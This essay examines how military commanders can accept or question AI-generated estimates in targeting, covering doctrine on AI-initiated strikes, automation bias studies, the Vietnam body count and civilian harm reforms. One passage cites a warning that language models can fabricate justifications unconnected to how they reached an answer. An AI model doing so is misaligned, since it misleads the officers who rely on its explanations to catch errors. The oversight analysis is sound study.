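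One disadvantage of a limit on harm is that it doesn't account for what the force would gain. The Army tells leaders to accept a risk only if the potential benefit outweighs the potential loss. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of killing a civilian. A strike with a 4% chance could go ahead even if it would destroy only an empty supply truck, but one with a 6% chance would need approval even to save the convoy. The commander could set different limits for different kinds of target, but each limit would still cover targets of unequal value.

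A limit set in advance also depends on the estimates staying accurate. If refugees move into an area after the software last received data on it, the software may still rate a strike there at 4% when the true chance is 12%. An officer who reviewed that strike individually might know about the refugees, but she might also miss them, as the reviewers at Minab missed the school. Case-by-case acceptance therefore helps only if the reviewer has information that the software lacks.

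Pentagon acquisition officials accept some risks before the commander is involved. When an official accepts a known flaw in a drone, the decision covers every later mission that uses the drone. A commander who sees an estimate of an 80% chance of success can't tell from the number alone whether it reflects the flaw.

Accepting risk in advance is safer when the acceptance expires. The commander can limit it to a certain number of strikes, a place and a period, and can withdraw it if conditions change. The Army's method requires leaders to keep checking during an operation whether risk levels have changed, but they can do this only if someone reports the changes.

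### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. Bloomberg News reviewed the changes and reported that a new chapter on the future of targeting predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine contrasts this with current practice, in which a human initiates the action. It also says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

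Letting AI initiate strikes while a human monitors would reverse what happens when nobody makes a decision. Suppose software proposes 60 strikes an hour and an officer needs two minutes to check each one, so she can check only 30. The other 30 wait if a human has to initiate every strike, but if AI initiates them and she only monitors, they go ahead unless she stops them without checking them. In practice, she would have accepted their risk in advance, when she or a superior set the software's limits.

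The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't by itself authorize such systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is about present systems, so it can be true even if the doctrine describes different future systems, but it offers little assurance about them.

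The doctrine also warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says that AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that require clear ethical guidelines. According to Bloomberg, it doesn't supply those guidelines. A separate presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Anthropic, an AI company whose tools the Pentagon has used in operations against Iran, fell out with the department partly because the company insists that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

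The strongest case for more automation is that software could catch mistakes people miss. The doctrine suggests that AI could compare data from several sources to confirm information about a target. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that a program could also check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check could reduce the risk of a mistaken target without letting AI initiate anything.

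Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever tool they use. But if AI initiates a strike, the software determines the timing. The commander can control it only by setting limits beforehand or by noticing the strike soon enough to stop it.

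## How a commander can question an estimate

A commander can question a model's estimate without recalculating it, by finding out what it depends on and whether any evidence outside the model supports it. When people misjudge a machine's advice, they tend either to accept bad advice without checking it or to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

### What players did in the CSBA wargames

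Clark and colleagues ran three wargames set around 2035. In the first, US forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist overthrow. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking US allies. In the third and hardest, they attacked a network of radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. Two US teams with roughly equal forces played against a scripted enemy. The traditional team planned by hand, while the mosaic team chose among plans from a simplified control system.

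One aim was to see whether commanders could come to trust the software's plans, and they quickly did. Players tended to accept its proposals "without significant question or analysis". They relied on the figure of merit to compare plans, despite its limits. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) warns against this kind of overreliance on quantitative metrics in software that proposes courses of action.

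The rules may have encouraged players to accept the system's plans. A player who disliked all three plans could not write her own. She had to change her task orders and run the system again, which took more effort than choosing one of the three. Clark and colleagues saw this restriction as an advantage because it kept players from relying on habitual tactics.

Players could also change other inputs, such as the enemy's strength, the priority of each task and the balance of crewed and uncrewed units. They learned how the software worked by watching how its proposals changed. But a player who knew how it responded to a stronger enemy might still not know how strong the enemy was.

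Players asked the most questions about unfamiliar plans. They wanted to know how the units would communicate, how the attack would unfold and why it needed a particular unit. The simplified system couldn't provide this information. Clark and colleagues want a real system to show how much each unit adds to the chance of success, partly so that commanders will be less inclined to break up the proposed force. But a commander deciding whether to accept a risk needs an explanation that helps her find reasons to reject the plan.

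In the third wargame, only the mosaic team achieved its objective. It planned faster and lost more units, but its losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's. Clark and colleagues caution that the mosaic team had more people, which may explain some of its extra activity, and that the traditional team might also have planned faster with a simulation tool. They recommend that future games use a live enemy team. The games show that people will readily accept such plans, but they don't establish that the plans are good enough to justify accepting them.

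### Changing an assumption

In *sensitivity testing*, a staff changes an assumption, runs the model again and sees how much the result changes. The staff has to keep the plan the same. In the wargames, new inputs led to new proposed plans, so a player who entered a stronger enemy would see plans made for that enemy but wouldn't learn how her first plan would do against it.

The test shows which assumptions matter, but not whether they are true. It can also miss combinations, like the two Iraqi preparations at 73 Easting that made a large difference only together. Ten assumptions with two possible values each produce 1,024 combinations. Running them all takes about 17 minutes if each run takes one second. If a commander has ten minutes and each run takes five, there is time for only two.

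When changing a factor hardly changes the estimate, the plan may not depend on that factor, or the model may leave it out. Suppose the staff doubles the enemy's jamming and the chance of success stays at 85%. The staff can then try an extreme case in which no unit can communicate at all. If the estimate is still 85%, and the plan plainly needs radio contact, the model doesn't account for lost communications.

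Rerunning the system also costs time, and it brings back the optimizer's curse if the commander keeps going until a plan scores well.

### Asking which inputs drove the result

Engineers can estimate an input's influence by removing it and recalculating. If the chance of success falls from 85% to 60% without a satellite image, the image contributed 25 percentage points. This can show that an estimate depends on a weak source, such as a ten-year-old database entry.

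The method can mislead when inputs overlap. Suppose an intercepted call gives the same location as the image. Removing either one alone doesn't change the estimate, so both look unimportant, but removing both lowers it by 25 points. A common remedy, the *Shapley value*, averages an input's effect over every order in which the engineers could remove the inputs. The image has no effect if it is removed first and a 25-point effect if it is removed second, so its Shapley value is 12.5 points, as is the call's.

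Even an accurate account of the inputs doesn't show that the probability is right. Suppose one program gives a plan a 60% chance of success and another gives it 90%, and both list surprise, clear weather and weak air defenses as the reasons. All three reasons may be true, and a commander would find them equally plausible beside either number. The programs weight the reasons differently, and only a comparison with real outcomes can show which weights are better.

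The explanation a large language model gives for an answer may have no connection with how it reached that answer. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that these models can fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept mistaken recommendations.

### Looking for evidence outside the model

An independent estimate is most useful if the person making it hasn't seen the software's figure. It can be simple. For a five-step attack to have an 85% chance of success, each step must work about 97% of the time. A commander can ask her communications officer how likely the radio link is to work if the enemy jams it. If he says 80%, the two estimates conflict. She then knows what to check, though the software may still be right. Agreement means less if both estimates come from the same intelligence.

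Independent opinions may become harder to get as software replaces staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. With a smaller staff, there are fewer people who might notice a mistake.

The record of similar cases can show whether earlier estimates were too high, but someone has to decide which cases are similar. Suppose a staff has results from 200 air attacks, of which 80% succeeded. Thirty of these were against coastal missile batteries, and 70% succeeded. Only four took place after the enemy began using decoys, and one succeeded. The last group is the most relevant but also the least reliable, because one more success would have doubled its rate to 50%. The drop gives a commander reason to doubt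 the 80% figure, but four attacks are too few to establish a new one.

Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that past performance, reliability and transparency aren't enough to evaluate such systems. He wants commanders to ask whether the system fits the environment where they are using it. A commander can begin by asking whether the case lies outside the training data. Engineers can program a warning for inputs beyond the range the model was trained on, or display the training cases most like the present one. A commander might then see that all the closest cases took place in a desert.

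The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because a battle full of decoys can look just like one without them if the inputs don't record whether the enemy uses decoys. Unfamiliar cases are also likely to be common in war. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* notes that military problems tend to be ambiguous and reliable data sparse, and forecasts that this will increase the need for people who can decide which predictions to make.

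### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject its advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Both have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which three people died because of errors in the Patriot missile's automated identification and an organizational habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the opposite mistake, the USS Vincennes' destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

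Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

In one study, people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors. But the study compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone through training.

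In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

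Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about the same as guessing. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they can't tell how much of it comes from training and how much from the kind of person who goes to West Point.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they thought the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-founded trust. But in the experiment, advisers with the better description were no more accurate, so the cadets were responding to a claim they couldn't check. A commander who hears only that a planning tool "has been tested" can't check that claim either.

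The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably inflated. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they report a total of 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 in which cadets would have received any AI advice at all (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions). The 45% therefore seems to include rounds in which participants were right at first, received advice that agreed with them and had no reason to change. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the AI.

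Stronger evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a replica of a real military targeting aid. They involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

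That result doesn't rule out excessive trust. If people approve 90% of mistaken recommendations from human officers and 80% of those from software, they trust the officers more but still approve far too many bad strikes on the software's advice. People may also behave differently in an experiment than they do at the end of a long shift.

Advice sometimes has no visible effect. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) reports an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot with a simulated gun. Some films had correct or incorrect labels like those from image-recognition software, and others had none. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, apparently because the cadets trusted their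 own eyes. A commander reading an 85% chance of success has nothing comparable to look at, so she may depend much more on the software.

Automation can also reduce discussion within a group. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which flight crews received incorrect automated cues. They followed those cues more often, and talked to one another less before deciding, than crews who used a paper checklist. Such reliance is likely to grow when a system is consistently accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied.

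### Whether explanations improve decisions

In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap in trust between the human and software conditions. The researchers also report that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. But whether closing the gap improves decisions depends on which recommendations people become more willing to approve.

Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are mistakes. These imaginary results show two ways an explanation might work:

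| Condition | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 15 |
| Explanation that raises trust in everything | 72 | 18 |
| Explanation that helps people find errors | 72 | 5 |

Both explanations reduce aversion by the same amount when a strike is sound, but the first leads officers to approve three more mistakes, while the second prevents ten. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations in an experiment only if they include recommendations they know to be wrong.

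Kahn and colleagues cite research supporting designs that prompt users to check the machine's output independently. The same research found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. To encourage independent checks, a planning tool could have an officer enter her own estimate before it displays its figure, or list the evidence against a plan next to the evidence for it.

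### Five questions before dawn

In the coastal battery example, the software estimates that the low-level attack by crewed aircraft has an 85% chance of success and an expected toll of two deaths among the aircrews. Suppose the commander has ten minutes to decide. She first writes down her limits, at least a 75% chance of success and no more than four expected deaths, so that she won't adjust them to suit the answers. The numbers below are also imaginary.

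*Which assumption could change the decision?* Her staff reruns the same plan with different assumptions, singly and in pairs. One matters most, that a strike last night destroyed the radar that guides the battery's air defenses. If it did, the attack has a 90% chance of success and one expected death. If the radar still works, the figures are 40% and 11 deaths. The software assumed a 90% chance that the radar was destroyed:

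chance of success = 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%

expected deaths = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.

The plan stays within both of her limits only if there is at least a 70% chance that the radar was destroyed.

*What is the evidence for that assumption?* A pilot saw an explosion, and the radar has been silent since. Both facts fit a destroyed radar, but they also fit a near miss after which the radar's crew switched it off.

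*What does someone who hasn't seen the estimate think?* An air defense officer puts the chance that the radar was destroyed at 60%. If the officer is right, the chance of success falls to 70% and the expected deaths rise to five, both outside their limits.

*How often have similar reports been right?* The staff compared 12 earlier reports of destroyed radars with later images and found that six were correct. A record this poor would occur less than once in 1,000 times if such reports were right 90% of the time, and about once in eight if they were right 70% of the time. The record is strong evidence against the software's assumption, but it doesn't rule out the 70% she needs.

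*Does the training data include a situation like this one?* The engineers' notes show that radar crews in the training simulations never switched off their equipment to hide, so the model had learned to treat a silent radar as destroyed.

| Question | Answer that supports going ahead | Answer that should stop her from accepting the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Which assumption could change the decision? | None within a plausible range | One could, and nobody knows how likely it is to be wrong |
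| What is the evidence for it? | Recent evidence from separate sources | Old or ambiguous evidence, or a single source |
| What does an independent person think? | An estimate within her limits | An estimate outside her limits that nobody can explain away |
| How often have similar reports been right? | About as often as the model assumes | Much less often, or no record and little margin for error |
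| Does the training data include a situation like this? | Yes, in the respects that matter | No, and the difference affects the critical assumption |

She learns from the first answer where to look, and the other four are reasons to doubt the estimate. So she should not accept the risk on the basis of the 85%, but she doesn't have to cancel the attack. She could send a drone to photograph the radar if it can report back in time. She could also choose the small drones, which have a 55% chance of success and no expected deaths. Sending the aircrews instead would add 30 percentage points to the chance of success and two expected deaths by the software's estimate, or 15 points and five deaths by the air defense officer's. She may still decide that the convoy is worth that risk, but it is much greater than the software's estimate of it.

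Ten minutes is enough only if the staff has prepared. Officers can look for evidence and ask for an independent opinion while the software reruns the plan. But nobody can assemble a record of 12 radar strikes or reconstruct the training data before dawn, so the last two questions depend on work done earlier. If the commander has time for only one question, she should name the assumption she worries about most and ask what evidence supports it.

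A commander also can't question the estimate behind every decision. Shereshevsky gives the example of an AI system that generates 50 targets a day, where a human-led process might find 100 in a year. At ten minutes each, questioning 50 targets would take more than eight hours. She can save time by concentrating on estimates close to her limits and on attacks that could do the most harm. But wrong intelligence can make a target look certain and an attack on it look harmless, so her staff should also question a few of the other estimates at random.

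## What quantified estimates did in the Vietnam War

In the Vietnam War, the US military measured its progress partly with numbers from officers who stood to gain from good results. From 1965, large American ground forces fought in South Vietnam against the North Vietnamese army and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. The war had no front line, so the American headquarters in Saigon, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), counted enemy dead and graded settlements. These figures influenced what commanders and two presidents believed about their chances of winning.

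### The body count and the crossover point

In February 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, the U.S. commander in Vietnam, his goals for the year. One was to destroy enemy forces as fast as the enemy could field new men. Officials used the term *crossover point* for the moment when enemy losses would exceed replacements and the enemy force would start to shrink.

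Commanders needed a figure for enemy losses to know whether they had reached their goal. Soldiers counted bodies after a fight, their unit reported the number, and headquarters added up the reports. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the Army measured progress in Vietnam, lists sources of error in these counts: double-counting, estimates, "possible" kills, exaggeration, and terrain that made bodies hard to find.

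Even modest errors could reverse the conclusion about whether the enemy force was growing or shrinking. Suppose the enemy replaces 8,000 men a month and units report killing 9,000. The enemy seems to be shrinking by 1,000 a month. If the units have overstated the true number by a fifth, they have killed only 7,500, and the enemy is growing by 500 a month.

War on the Rocks, drawing on Daddis, argues that the worst inaccuracies in the body count arose among units in the field, because the count created perverse incentives to exaggerate and officers relied on it too heavily as a measure of success. Some units could also count dead civilians as enemies. During Operation Cedar Falls in January 1967, American officers presumed that every civilian man in the Iron Triangle, an insurgent stronghold near Saigon, was Viet Cong.

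The count also missed many communist soldiers who died where no American or South Vietnamese troops could count them, so the overall total may not have been too high. But nobody could tell how far the overcounting and undercounting canceled out. The military kept a much better count of its own dead, whom it could check by name. *The War in Numbers*, a chapter on the war's statistics, calls the weekly figures for Americans killed in combat quite accurate.

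Even an accurate body count would have left out much of what mattered. In Operation Attleboro, in late 1966, American units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on the Viet Cong's 9th Division. The division withdrew toward Cambodia but came back when the Americans left, and the Viet Cong kept their political hold on the villages. Two weeks after Operation Cedar Falls, which had 720 reported enemy dead, a senior American officer found the Iron Triangle "literally crawling" with what appeared to be Viet Cong. In a 1974 survey of Army generals who had served in Vietnam, 55% called the kill ratio (enemy deaths compared with American deaths) a misleading way to estimate progress.

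### The Hamlet Evaluation System

McNamara also wanted to know how many people lived safely under the South Vietnamese government. On his instructions, the Pentagon created the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), which began in 1967. A hamlet is a small settlement, usually one of several in a village. Ctrl + All's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HAMLA) Files, 1967* describes one record per hamlet per month, with answers to questions about the hamlet's security, politics and economy.

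American district advisers supplied the data for the Hamlet Evaluation System. In the original version, an adviser graded each hamlet from A to E on 18 indicators, half about security and half about development, and a computer averaged the grades. Hamlets under enemy control got a V. Officials counted people in hamlets graded A, B or C as relatively secure. At the end of 1967, they put about two-thirds of the population in that group.

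High development scores could offset low security scores in the average, hiding the danger it was meant to measure. If an A counts as 5 and an E as 1, a hamlet that gets 2 on every security indicator and 4 on every development indicator averages 3, or a C. A good school and a clinic could therefore raise the average enough for residents to count as relatively secure despite the hamlet's low security scores.

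The advisers were also grading their own work, since their job was to help make these hamlets secure. Daddis writes that most American officers arrived knowing little about how to assess a war against insurgents and even less about the local culture. An adviser with 50 hamlets had to assign 900 grades a month.

A later version asked 169 questions and used a statistical formula to combine the answers into a security rating. This made it harder for an adviser to aim for a particular grade, though he still supplied the answers. The ratings also affected the people in the hamlets, because planners used hamlet security as one factor in assigning weekly bombing missions.

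Feichtinger (2022) argues in *Computing Counterinsurgency* that the system couldn't adequately capture the movement of refugees. Suppose ten hamlets have 1,000 people each and six are secure, so the secure share of the population is 60%. If the army empties two of the insecure hamlets and moves their residents to the secure ones, the share rises to 80%, although no hamlet has become safer and 2,000 people have lost their homes. Operation Cedar Falls created thousands of refugees in a similar way.

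National totals also hid differences between regions. President Johnson later recalled that by early 1967 most of his advisers felt the war was turning strongly in South Vietnam's favor. In July 1967, a senior American adviser in the northern provinces reported that, to an unknown degree, the people there still had the same reasons to rebel as before 1954.

### The 1967 dispute over enemy strength

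The crossover calculation also required an estimate of the size of the enemy force. At a net loss of 5,000 a month, a force of 285,000 would last less than five years, while a force of 500,000 would last more than eight. In 1967, MACV's and the CIA's estimates of enemy strength differed by about as much as these two figures do.

The CIA analyst Sam Adams described the dispute as a question of whom to count as enemies in South Vietnam, in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1984). Both sides counted regular soldiers. They disagreed mainly about irregular forces, especially the part-time militia who defended hamlets. Ford, in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, gives these estimates:

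| Source | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies, July 1966 | 285,000–305,000 |
| Sam Adams, December 1966 | 600,000 |
| MACV, May 1967 | 292,000 |
| CIA, May 1967 | about 500,000, possibly more |
| Agreement in Saigon, September 1967 | 249,000, with no figure for militia |
| US intelligence agencies, November 1967 | 188,000–208,000, with no figure for militia |

The totals in the first and last rows aren't comparable, because the agencies had changed their categories. The difference of about 100,000 men therefore doesn't show how many men the enemy lost in those 16 months.

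Leaving out the militia could also distort the crossover calculation. If soldiers counted dead militia members as enemy losses while headquarters left living ones out of its estimate of enemy strength, the losses would look larger relative to the force than they were.

MACV had some reasonable arguments for leaving out part-time fighters. They were hard to classify, there was little intelligence about them, and MACV considered them militarily unimportant. But its leaders also worried about publicity. In August 1967, General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, warned that including two groups of militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, when MACV had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000. He feared that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion".

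The CIA sent George Carver, its director's adviser on Vietnam, to Saigon in September to settle the figure. Carver reported that MACV's officers seemed to be under orders to keep the total below 300,000. A CIA colleague of Carver's said that Robert Komer, who ran the program to win control of the countryside, told Carver that the true figure was "beside the point" because publishing a much larger one would cause a public disaster. Carver then largely accepted MACV's position. Participants disagree about whether the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered him to, but Helms had made clear that he wanted an agreed figure.

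Ford was a former CIA officer writing for the agency's own history staff, so his account may favor the CIA. But two former MACV intelligence officers, General Joseph McChristian and Colonel Gaines Hawkins, supported its main claim. They testified in a later libel trial that they had known the 300,000 limit was artificial and that the true number was almost certainly much higher. Carver continued to defend the agreement, arguing that the enemy's failure to follow up its offensive in early 1968 showed that the lower figures were about right. This is weak evidence, since heavy losses in the offensive could also explain the failure.

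### Expectations before the Tet offensive

The November estimate put its low figures in a table near the front, while the warning that the enemy's total strength was "considerably greater" came later, in the text. The estimate also predicted that the enemy could continue some forms of struggle, but "at greatly reduced levels". About a week later, Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy was "certainly losing".

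At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam. The scale of the offensive stunned the Johnson administration and the public, who had heard for months that the enemy was growing weaker.

The low estimate was only part of the reason for the surprise. North Korea had just seized an American ship, and officials were also occupied with other crises. The CIA's Saigon office had warned in December that the war was probably near a turning point, but Carver told the White House that the warning rested on questionable assumptions. Even a correct total would not have revealed the date or the targets.

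One commander did act on his doubts about the numbers. Major General Frederick Weyand, who commanded US forces around Saigon, believed MACV greatly underestimated local Viet Cong forces, and enemy radio traffic also worried him. He persuaded Westmoreland to bring troops back toward the capital instead of sending them to sweep the countryside. Ford thinks such precautions saved Saigon and the Americans there from disaster.

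### The McNamara fallacy

The pollster Daniel Yankelovich coined the phrase "McNamara fallacy" in a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York on October 15, 1971. He was talking about marketing, and used McNamara's methods as an example of what happens when people apply measurement too literally. He described four steps:

| Step | Yankelovich's description | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "measure whatever can be easily measured" | "okay as far as it goes" |
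| 2 | "disregard that which can't be easily measured or give it an arbitrary quantitative value" | "artificial and misleading" |
| 3 | "presume that what can't be measured easily really isn't very important" | "blindness" |
| 4 | "say that what can't be easily measured really doesn't exist" | "suicide" |

MACV's treatment of irregular forces closely matches these steps. It kept the same oddly precise figure of 112,760 irregulars for more than a year and a half, then argued that the militia were militarily unimportant, and finally got them removed from the total.

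In 1967, MACV's staff had a rough figure for the militia, but MACV's leaders wanted to leave it out because it was too high. The fallacy Yankelovich described, in which people ignore something because it is hard to measure, doesn't explain this, and better measurement would not have solved the problem.

McNamara trusted the official measures of the war less in 1967 than in 1962. In May 1962, he told a reporter that "every quantitative measure we have shows we're winning this war." By December 1965, he was telling Johnson that they had been too optimistic. In April 1967, he asked the CIA for its own regular estimates of enemy strength because he no longer trusted those from MACV, the U.S. military command in Vietnam.

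### Too many numbers or too little analysis

Daddis argues that, contrary to the common view, the Army did not rely only on body counts. MACV's monthly progress reports also covered measures such as air sorties, weapons losses, road security and hamlet defenses. In Daddis's view, officers gathered huge amounts of data without working out which figures showed progress toward their goals, so MACV measured everything and "in a real sense, measured nothing". He blames inexperience with this kind of war and the lack of an agreed strategy. A body count made some sense against North Vietnamese regiments, but it couldn't show whether a village in the Mekong Delta was becoming free of insurgents.

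Ben Connable, an analyst at RAND, puts more of the blame on adding up figures at headquarters. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) summarizes his argument that assessments of such wars rely too heavily on aggregated quantitative data. The refugee example supports his argument, because someone who knew the ten hamlets would not have mistaken the move for progress.

Defenders of quantitative analysis point out that analysts were often among the doubters. The Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis suggested in 1967 that the enemy was recovering from its heavy losses, which undermined the case for attrition. Alain Enthoven, the office's former head, and his colleague Wayne Smith argued in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that the war had suffered from too little systematic analysis.

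These positions are more compatible than they sound, because MACV could collect too many figures while its staff did too little to test them. The 1967 dispute also shows that more analysis was not always enough, since the CIA had studied the irregular forces carefully and its figure was still not adopted.

Later scholars have found the hamlet data useful. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) used the ratings to study killings of civilians and found that the violence depended on how much control each side had over an area. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) used data from individual hamlets to test the effect of bombing and found that it shifted control toward the Viet Cong. If so, bombing hamlets because they had poor security ratings could have made their ratings worse.

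Data good enough for these studies can still mislead a president. If every adviser graded his hamlets one letter too high, the reported share of people in "secure" hamlets would be too large, but a scholar could still tell which hamlets were safer. Comparisons become unreliable when the bias varies, for example if advisers exaggerated most in the districts where their superiors pressed hardest for progress.

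### Interested reports and physical measurements

Random errors tend to cancel out when headquarters adds up many reports, but errors from a shared incentive don't. If 1,000 units each exaggerate by a fifth, the total is a fifth too high. A machine-learning model trained on those reports would learn the exaggeration too, and its estimates would look well calibrated if analysts checked them against more reports of the same kind.

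Blast predictions don't depend on reports in this way, because engineers can explode the same type of warhead repeatedly and measure the pressure with instruments. Another laboratory can repeat the tests, and nobody has to decide who counts as an enemy. The results may still be wrong for a crowded street, but further tests can reduce that error.

In a collateral damage estimate, the hazard radius comes largely from tests and physical models, while the identity of the target and the number of people nearby may depend on reports. An analyst whose commander is eager to strike has a reason to assume that a building is nearly empty, and a unit that investigates its own strike has a reason to find few civilian dead. Vietnam therefore gives a commander more reason to question the number of occupants than the hazard radius. She can ask who supplied that number and whether a higher one would have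 caused that person trouble.

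## Whether civilian harm reforms correct the estimates

To correct its estimates of civilian harm, a military has to compare them with the results of its strikes and change its methods when the two disagree. In 2022 and 2023 the Pentagon adopted reforms that would have supplied much of the data for this. In 2025 it cut most of the staff working on the reforms and stopped work on the shared database before commands could use it. The Pentagon's casualty report for 2025 gives death tolls for three strikes in Yemen, but no estimates to compare them with.

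### Five steps from a prediction to a correction

Suppose analysts predict two civilian casualties for each of 50 night strikes on apartment buildings, or 100 in all, and investigators later find 300. To learn from this, the staff must record each prediction before the strike, find out what happened, compare the two, change the procedure and tell commanders about the change. If investigators find that the analysts underestimated how many people were at home, the staff could triple the nighttime population densities in its tables.

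A missing step can make the others useless. Without recorded predictions, nobody can tell whether the analysts expected 100 casualties or 500. If the staff corrects the tables but tells nobody, a commander who has learned to triple the old estimates will keep doing so, and her figures will be three times too high.

### What the reforms planned

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) listed 133 actions under 11 objectives, which the Pentagon aimed to complete by the end of September 2025. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), also known as DoDI 3000.17, made many of the same duties standing policy. Together they addressed each step, at least in part:

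| Step | What the reforms planned |
|---|---|
| Record the prediction | Command software would send data on operations to a shared data platform |
| Find out what happened | Assessment cells at the commands would review reports of harm |
| Compare | A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would analyze the data |
| Change the procedure | Commands would build the lessons into their targeting |
| Tell commanders | Civilian harm officers and training courses would spread the findings |

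The platform would have held data on operations with and without reported civilian harm. A database of harmful strikes alone can't give a rate, since 30 harmful strikes are a third of 90 strikes but only 1% of 3,000. However, the plan didn't list the collateral estimate among the platform's contents, though the estimate might have arrived with other data from the command software.

Assessment cells decide whether it is "more likely than not" that a US operation hurt civilians. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025, explains the method. A cell first needs the date, time and place of the reported harm, then looks for a US operation that matches. It accepts the report of harm if there is reason to believe that the operation hurt civilians and no stronger reason to believe that it didn't, so an evenly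 balanced case counts as harm under this wording. The people who assess a strike must not have taken part in it.

Congress required the Pentagon by law to operate the Center of Excellence. The 2022 plan gave it about 30 staff at first and 50 to 70 later. Besides analyzing data, the Center would regularly check whether earlier recommendations were still in effect and working.

The actions on targeting were less specific. They required commands to build lessons about civilian harm into their targeting, and intelligence officials to add information such as Oak Ridge's population data to their databases. Commands and officials could do this without analysts learning that their nighttime estimates were too low by a factor of three.

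The Pentagon also lacked an agreed way to tell whether the plan worked. In March 2024, GAO recommended goals and measures for evaluating its effect, but the Pentagon rejected the recommendation, according to an evaluation of the reforms by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026).

### What the Pentagon built by early 2025

The inspector general found progress by February 2025. The Pentagon had opened the Center, hired specialists and revised eight of its joint doctrine publications. Most commands had set up assessment cells, though only a few had practiced using them. None of the 11 objectives was complete. The evaluation's summary lists seven as mostly complete, but its appendix lists six.

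The Army had finished three of five trial versions of the data platform and planned to put it into use on October 1, 2025. The inspector general describes the platform as on track, but also reports that users who tested it found it unusable, with significant problems in its data management and interfaces. Because of these problems, it might have missed that date even with full funding.

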